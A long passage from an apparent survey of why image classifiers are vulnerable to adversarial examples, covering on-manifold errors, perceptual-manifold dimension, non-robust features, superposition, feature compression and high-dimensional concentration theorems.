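Some failures lie within the region of normal data. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for failures inside and outside this region on four sets of images: handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), faces (CelebA) and their own set, FONTS. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A known formula generates every FONTS image, so they knew exactly which region, or manifold, the images occupy.

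They first made ordinary adversarial examples and found the nearest point on the manifold to each. On FONTS this was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. This agrees with the dimpled account, but a random change would also leave the manifold nearly at right angles, because images of a given letter in a given typeface can vary in only six ways in a space of 784 dimensions.

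They then searched along the manifold. For FONTS, they changed the shift, shear, scale and rotation by gradient steps until the network gave a wrong answer. For the other sets, they trained a separate generative model for each class and searched over its input numbers. Since each model had learned only one class, its output should keep the original label. These on-manifold adversarial examples were significantly harder to find, but they existed for all four sets. One 8 had lost its tail, and one pullover had lost its collar. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already found errors of this kind with artificial data on two concentric spheres.

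Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that an on-manifold adversarial example is a test error found by searching, because the image could have appeared in the test set. In support of this, training on such examples lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images, and less on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models imitated the data less well.

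Stutz and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues therefore agree about ordinary attacks. Shamir and colleagues measured the closest failures, including on ImageNet, but only roughly approximated the manifold. Stutz and colleagues show that networks can also fail on the manifold, but they limited how far their search could change the generating numbers, so their on-manifold examples usually change the pixels more than ordinary adversarial examples do. They knew the manifold exactly only for simple letters, and many of their on-manifold faces did not look realistic. A defender cannot stop on-manifold errors by rejecting unusual inputs, because on-manifold inputs are not unusual.

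### How much of the input space does a class occupy?

We can learn little about the rest of the input space from the distance to the nearest error. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied that space in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. Most of the inputs in the set for "cat" need not look like cats.

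To sample this set, they start from uniform random noise and run activation maximisation until the confidence passes 90 per cent. They repeat this with new noise up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the points spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, it is

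(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

A cloud that varies equally in three directions and not at all in the others has a ratio of 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The second measure, two nearest neighbours, depends only on local distances. For each point, it compares the distances to the closest and second-closest points. In d dimensions, the second-closest point is more than t times as far away as the closest for a share t⁻ᵈ of the points. For t = 2, that is half the points on a line, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Fitting this rule to the sample gives an estimate of d. The estimate is too low unless the number of points grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional sets it is only a lower bound.

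An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 for each class, out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 80 per cent, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

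Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP, defining the set as images whose embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.6 with the embedding of a caption. Photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a matching caption. For full-size images, captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" gave participation ratios above 135,000. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result, so the size of the set evidently depends little on the caption's meaning. Samples for both kinds of caption looked like noise.

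### Why a high-dimensional set should be close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because these sets fill so much of the input space that every image is close to all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model, in which the set for a class is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

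(D − d)/6 + ( max(0, √(d/6) − R) )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid reaches out a distance R to meet it, which leaves the second.

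With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for a set of 10 dimensions and 2 for a set of 3,060. In their simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the largest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The model explains why sets of higher dimension are closer, but the distances it predicts are still larger than those of real adversarial examples.

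The argument predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, both measures of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, though the most robust networks still had participation ratios of around 250 and neighbour estimates of around 150. As dimension fell, the squared distance from the starting noise to the sampled point rose from almost zero to about 600. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends. Recognisable pictures appeared only in the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy, for example, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked like those animals.

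### What the dimension measures

For any CIFAR-10 network, however robust, the set of images it assigns to a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. This is because confidence changes continuously with the input, so an image above 90 per cent stays above it under a small enough change in any direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples from the set spread across directions, not the set's dimension or volume. The ten classes' sets never overlap, because two classes cannot both have more than 90 per cent confidence in the same image, so on average each set fills at most a tenth of the input space.

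The starting points may also account for part of the measured dimension. Each search begins from fresh noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops at the first image that passes the threshold. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's ratio is 3,060, and its searches moved so little that the samples were still essentially the starting noise. For the most robust networks, the squared distance from the starting noise is about 600, more than the 512 expected between two unrelated random images, so their samples had lost most of their resemblance to that noise.

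This weakens the second prediction in particular. If samples that move less keep more of the noise's dimension, then distance and dimension will be related whatever the shape of the set. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from real images, and found slightly shorter distances that closely tracked those from noise. That makes the distances more relevant to adversarial examples, but it does not address the effect of the starting points on dimension. Continuing to move the samples at random inside the set after they reach it, and then measuring their dimension, would help to separate this effect from that of the set's shape.

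An attacker can make an ordinary network highly confident in any chosen class by making a tiny change to almost any noise image. This agrees with the results on fooling images.

The evidence across networks is also correlational. The training that made these networks robust may have lowered the dimension as a side effect, so lowering it by other means might not make a network robust. One of the 18 networks had 43.21 per cent robust accuracy although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so considerable robustness is possible with very high-dimensional sets. The sets of robust networks also do not shrink towards the data manifold, since their main directions of variation matched those of real images only slightly better than chance.

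To show that the dimension causes the vulnerability, researchers would have to change the geometry directly and then attack the network. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment inside the network in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained each hidden layer to bring images of the same class together and keep different classes apart. Their networks withstood random noise and the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, better than ordinarily trained ones, but a network can resist a single-step attack and still fail against projected gradient ascent.

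## What in a network's learned features makes it vulnerable?

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, sometimes into giving the same wrong label. The weights that training leaves unset can't be the whole cause, because they start at different random values in each network and would give each network its own errors. Networks trained on similar pictures must share some weaknesses, and most of what they have in common is what they have learned.

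### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a tiny change to the image.

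"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every picture, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, if the average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1, the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

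They also analyse two classes of normally distributed points, which show why an accurate classifier would use such a feature. Suppose each point has two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone gives the right class 84 per cent of the time, and the second alone 98 per cent. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical point (1, 0.1) has a weighted total of 5, and lowering its second measurement by 0.125 brings the total to zero, the boundary between the classes. An attacker would have to move the point eight times as far to fool a classifier that used only the first measurement.

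The boundary is tilted here too, because the weights point mostly along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, but in this case that direction is the best predictor of the class, and more data would not remove the tilt.

### Filtering the training pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter, assuming that it had learned to ignore them. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and changed it in 1,000 gradient steps so that the filter network's activations in the layer before the output matched those for the first image. They then gave the changed image the first image's label. Patterns that the filter network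 ignores should stay as they were in the random image, so they cannot help to predict the label.

They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. They also built a control set with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
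|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Changing only the data let ordinary training produce a network with part of the filter network's robustness. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most a further 2 points, but its clean accuracy fell by about 10 points.

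Robust features may also not be enough to make a network robust when it is trained without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained image encoders this way on robust features, and AutoAttack defeated most of the encoders' robustness.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

The control images mostly resembled the randomly chosen pictures, so their labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained on them still learned to classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of a targeted attack on an ordinary network, changing the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. The resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

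In the random-label set, they drew the target class at random. In the next-class set, the target was always the next class on the list, so altered aeroplanes were labelled "car" and altered cars "bird". They trained new networks on each set and tested them on normal pictures with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
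| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class set is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible aeroplane would label every test aeroplane a car and score near zero. The network scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, which means that it learned to recognise cars largely from the faint changes that the attack had added to aeroplanes.

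Another possible explanation for the random-label result is that the network learns from small changes to robust features, which Goh (2019) tested in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the label each time, and a network could learn from this small, consistent shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features, all of them robust. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after learning from the random-label set, but only 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing, after learning from the next-class set. The robust features in the next-class set still point to the original class, because the attack is too weak to reverse them.

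### Why adversarial examples transfer

If the faint patterns are in the data, networks with different designs will learn many of the same ones, so a change that reverses the patterns for one network will reverse them for another. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this transfer to networks learning similar weights, and the shared patterns would explain why the weights are similar.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a next-class set made by attacking a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. The designs that learned most from the next-class set were also the easiest to fool with those examples. Five designs is a small sample, but an experiment in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) suggests the same link, although Nakkiran meant it as an objection.

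### Adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool only one network. Each step of the attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks for the right class, which steers the search away from changes that would mislead those ten. This attack and the standard one each succeeded on the target network at least 98.6 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then tried the examples on a freshly trained network, and also repeated the next-class experiment with each attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5.

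| Attack | Fools a new network | Accuracy on correct labels after next-class training | Accuracy on next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to give the visible objects their wrong labels, but learned nothing that helped it classify correctly labelled pictures. A network therefore has many weaknesses that do not correspond to any useful pattern. Nakkiran suggests that the input gradient has one part that resembles the target class and another, more random part that points off the data manifold. A standard attack follows both parts, while Nakkiran's mostly follows the random one. This fits the evidence that training does not determine the slope in many off-manifold directions.

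Nakkiran also built a problem in which overfitting alone causes the vulnerability. Every picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9 per cent of them, including those with wrong labels. It then misclassified almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

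Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that standard attacks reverse useful features, so removing the bugs would not be enough. They say they never claimed that adversarial examples could not be bugs. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their view, because the examples without useful patterns are the ones that fail to transfer.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to dismiss. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all normal data and differs only elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, so their presence reveals nothing about the data. The next-class experiment does not depend on the definition, because a network would have learned nothing useful from a pattern that agreed with the visible object on normal data and was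 otherwise meaningless.

Li and colleagues dispute how far non-robust features are a property of the data. They found that these features help a great deal in ordinary training with labels but very little in three kinds of training without labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. Robust features stayed useful in all of them. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This does not contradict the next-class experiment, which used only training with labels, but it limits how far that experiment's explanation of transfer applies to networks trained in other ways.

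### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features inside its layers. Each layer turns an input picture into a list of activations, and many researchers assume that each feature, such as "has fur", corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. The activations are then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if few features are active at once, the network can store many more features along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

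To read off feature j, a later layer measures how far the activations h extend along that feature's direction vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

where aⱼ and aᵢ are strengths. The sum is called interference, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. In a typical picture without a dog, three of them might be active at a strength of 1, giving a "dog" reading of 0.3. The network has learned to subtract 0.3 from the reading and treat anything below zero as zero, so no dog registers. Suppose an attacker starts from a blank picture and can change every feature's strength by up to 0.2. Raising "dog" alone gives a reading of 0.2, which is too low to register. Raising the 50 others as well adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, for a total of 1.2, or 0.9 after the subtraction. That is more than the 0.7 a real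 dog at a strength of 1 would give. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features instead of pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that as superposition formed in very small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

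### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions. Their toy model squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

where each column of W is one feature's direction and b holds the learned subtractions. The rarer each feature is in the training inputs, the more features the network stores, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with a single gradient step, a tenth as long as a typical input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

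Networks trained adversarially on the same kinds of input stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs used for testing, which Gorton and Lewis argue should weaken the trend they found. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so that amount alone cannot explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features leave a network less vulnerable than others.

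Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure feature overlap indirectly in the image classifier ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few features chosen out of a large learned set. The reconstruction should be worse if the layer packs in many overlapping features. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with adversarial ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and found that the more robust networks gave consistently better reconstructions with the same number of features. They could think of no explanation other than less overlap, but the robust networks' activations may simply vary in fewer directions, whether or not their features overlap less.

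Adversarial examples also activated more features in an ordinary ResNet-18. In its last stage, normal pictures activated 126 features on average, compared with 351 for pictures altered by projected gradient ascent and only 128 for those altered by the single-step attack. An attack that exploits interference should activate more features, but other unusual pictures might do so too.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and then measure the effect on robustness. Their ResNet-18 results show at most that robustness reduces superposition. They do not show how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition causes.

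### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such an intervention by narrowing one layer of a network. They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Anyone can recalculate the right answer after an attack, so there is no doubt about whether the network is wrong. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If Wₑ holds the weights leading into that layer and wₛ and wₜ are the directions of the original class and the wrong one, the most effective change to the input is proportional to

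Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Attacks found by projected gradient ascent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same task gave an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data determine which features overlap, and the overlaps determine which attacks work. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged the class directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made the evidence for certain pairs of classes appear together, 33 per cent transferred. When they arranged the classes in a circle, with neighbours often appearing together, the networks learned nearly identical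 arrangements and 98 per cent transferred.

For real images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of unrelated classes, such as ship and horse. They predicted these changes from the overlaps between the class directions alone. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with 10 dimensions, so overlap between the class directions is not the only cause of vulnerability. Accuracy was also much lower with the narrowest layer, at 58.7 per cent against 89.3 per cent.

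This effect can occur without a deliberately narrowed layer. When Stevinson and colleagues removed that layer and penalised large weights more strongly, the images' activations occupied 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

### Which features does adversarial training drop?

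*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used Gorton and Lewis's toy model to connect superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi scaled 30 of the 100 input features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinarily trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels. In this account, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

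The exact match is less surprising than it looks. The attack's length is a tenth of a typical input's, or roughly 1 here, while a weak feature's value is at most about a fifth of that. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and dropping one barely reduces the network's reconstruction accuracy. Elimadi also chose the range of rarity in which adversarial training drops more features than ordinary training. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain is possible, but not that it operates in an image classifier, whose features do not divide into two groups that differ thirtyfold in strength.

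### Feature compression

The accounts so far concern which patterns a network uses and how it stores them. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (2024, presented at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they use so little of each pattern. They compare a network with what they treat as the best possible classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest data point.

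Their simplest theorem applies to d training points in d dimensions, each with its own class and with coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes a linear network that gives each training point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others.

1. Any two of the points are very probably at least about √(2d) apart, so the closest-point classifier withstands any change shorter than about √(2d)/2.
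2. The network's score for one class must be 0 at the d − 1 other points, so the weights that produce it must be at right angles to all of them. In d dimensions, this leaves a single direction.
3. A point has a length of about √d, but its extent along that one direction is usually only about 1. The network recognises the point from this sliver alone.
4. A change of roughly constant length, whatever d is, can therefore remove the sliver and create the one that identifies another class.

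With 3,072 dimensions, the closest-point classifier withstands changes up to a length of about 39, while a change of about 2 is typically enough to make the network misclassify the input. The ratio of the second length to the first shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues prove similar results for deeper linear networks and for a problem with 2ᵈ points in two classes.

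The same relation holds approximately for non-linear networks. Let θ be the angle between the input gradient and the straight line from the picture to the closest picture of another class. If the gradient's length stays about the same, an attacker needs to move the picture only about |cos θ| times the length of that line. This angle is Tanay and Griffin's tilt, measured for a single picture. In a small non-linear network with 17 inputs, the predicted and actual ratios were both about 0.15.

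Real pictures give weaker support. Gao and colleagues tested five handwritten 7s, comparing each with a 1 made by erasing part of its stroke. Adding up the angle's effect along the whole line predicted the attack's size well for four digits but gave less than half the actual size for the fifth. For four photographs of spaniels that the attack turned into Afghan hounds, the predictions ranged from very close to less than half the actual size. The four attacks were nearly equal in length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which may reflect the attack's settings more than the photographs.

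The theorem's strict assumptions are a poor fit for image classifiers, which have a few classes with many examples of each, and few of which produce exact scores. The closest-point classifier is also an idealised benchmark, because it in effect knows every possible input, and the nearest photograph of a hound does not show where a spaniel stops looking like a spaniel. The phrase "root cause" in the title is stronger than the proofs justify. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs to cover more kinds of data, network and training.

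### Which accounts compete?

The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are mostly compatible. Non-robust features explain what a standard attack reverses, and superposition explains how changes that look unrelated to a class can raise its score. Both explanations attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to regularities in the data. Stevinson and colleagues differ from Ilyas and colleagues in holding that the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

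Each cause can also act alone. The example with two measurements has as many dimensions as features, so it involves no superposition, yet its most accurate classifier is fragile. In the artificial evidence task, overlap makes a network fragile although every input is legitimate evidence. With Nakkiran's black and white pictures, a network becomes fragile without either cause, by memorising wrong labels. So no single mechanism explains all adversarial examples, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a full-sized image network.

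The main dispute is over the remedy. Ilyas and colleagues, like Elimadi, hold that a robust network stops using fragile patterns. Gao and colleagues reply that a fragile pattern may be a fragment of a robust one, in which case a robust network should use the whole pattern rather than discard the fragment. Lu, a co-author, said in a University of Iowa statement (2026) that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data".

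The two remedies may be compatible, because a network could store fewer features overall while basing each one on more of what distinguishes the classes. The recognisable pictures that activation maximisation produces from adversarially trained networks would be consistent with either view.

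## Does high dimension make vulnerability unavoidable?

In the explanations so far, vulnerability comes from things that a designer might change, such as a network's starting weights, the features it learns or the way it stores them. But some mathematicians argue that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input lies close to one that gets a different answer, whatever the classifier.

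### Why almost every point is close to any large region

The argument depends on a fact called concentration of measure. Suppose half the surface of a ball of radius 1 is coloured red. In three dimensions, the red half and the points within 0.1 of it make up 55 per cent of the surface. In 500 dimensions, they make up at least 94.8 per cent.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Almost every point therefore lies near the equator, whichever direction you choose as north. The red region can also cover much less than half of the sphere. In n dimensions, a cap around the north pole that holds 1 per cent of the surface begins at a height of about 2.33/√n. With 500 dimensions that is 0.10, so a typical point near the equator only has to move about that far to enter the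 cap.

A cap is also the best case for a defender because, of all regions with a given share of the surface, it is furthest from the other points on average. Mathematicians call results of this kind isoperimetric inequalities, and Daniely used one to prove that random convolutional networks are vulnerable.

### The two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on a task where they knew the right answer for every input. The task was to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on, where the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

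They next searched for errors by gradient ascent on the loss, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its own sphere, so that its correct label did not change and it stayed within the region of normal data. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors using the same search.

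A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's are learned. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but many of the α's were outside the range. For a typical point the wrong coefficients average out, while an attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network at a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again, because training lowers the average loss and not the worst one.

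They proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For 99 per cent accuracy Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528, the number of values in an ImageNet picture. Doubling the distance in 500 dimensions would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Sixty trained networks of three different designs all came close to the limit for their error rates.

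The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and this task has a simple classifier that makes none. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a classifier can measure the length of the input. With a threshold halfway between the spheres, at 1.15, no change shorter than 0.15 to a point on either sphere can alter the answer.

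Networks trained on real pictures also seem to be far less robust than the limit allows. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary classifier that is wrong on 1 per cent of digits, with all the errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, it was only 1.3. The arrangement of the digits therefore allows about five times as much robustness as the network achieved at a similar error rate.

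### Theorems about every classifier

Later theorems also cover classifiers that make no errors on normal data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With at least the following probability, a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image that gets a different label:

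1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how crowded the class is. It is the highest density of the class's images divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the cube. This version of the formula comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected an error in the exponent of the published theorem.

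If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3 per cent of them. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so a change of that length is enough for images of any size. By comparison, two random images the size of CIFAR-10's are typically about 23 apart.

But U can be enormous. If the images of a class use only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes that fill a large part of the cube, which excludes classes such as photographs of cats.

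The theorem is even weaker for ℓ∞ budgets, where the same formula usually guarantees nothing at a budget like 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions come close to this limit, so a better proof would not strengthen the result much. A classifier can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could still push normal images into that region.

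Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption about the data. They suppose that a generator turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image, and that it is smooth, so that moving the d numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

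1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, that is 83 per cent of images. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d and L is 1, a change of 2 is a fifth of an image's length when d is 100, and a fiftieth when d is 10,000. The generator could have produced the altered images, so these failures lie on the data manifold. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many adversarial examples, which is another reason for attacks to transfer.

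They then calculated the limit for CIFAR-10, using a trained generator with 100 input numbers. According to the limit, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images will change label after a change no larger than 10 per cent of the image's length as a vector. In practice, a change of 0.02 per cent was enough to relabel a quarter of the images for an ordinary network, and 0.2 per cent was enough for an adversarially trained one, which is still 50 times smaller than the limit. The generator only approximates real photographs, and the limit may not be tight, but this geometric argument explains very little of the vulnerability they measured.

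### Data packed into small regions

These theorems assume that the data are spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines data that are not. It first proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny part of the input space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This is because an image that withstands every change of length ε must lie at least ε from the edge of its class's region, and in many dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far from the edge. Reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1 per cent, for example, leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

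Tight packing alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be packed into the same place. Pal and colleagues' second theorem also requires the classes' small regions to lie more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. A classifier can then label everything within ε of a region with that region's class, and it will be robust except on the overlap.

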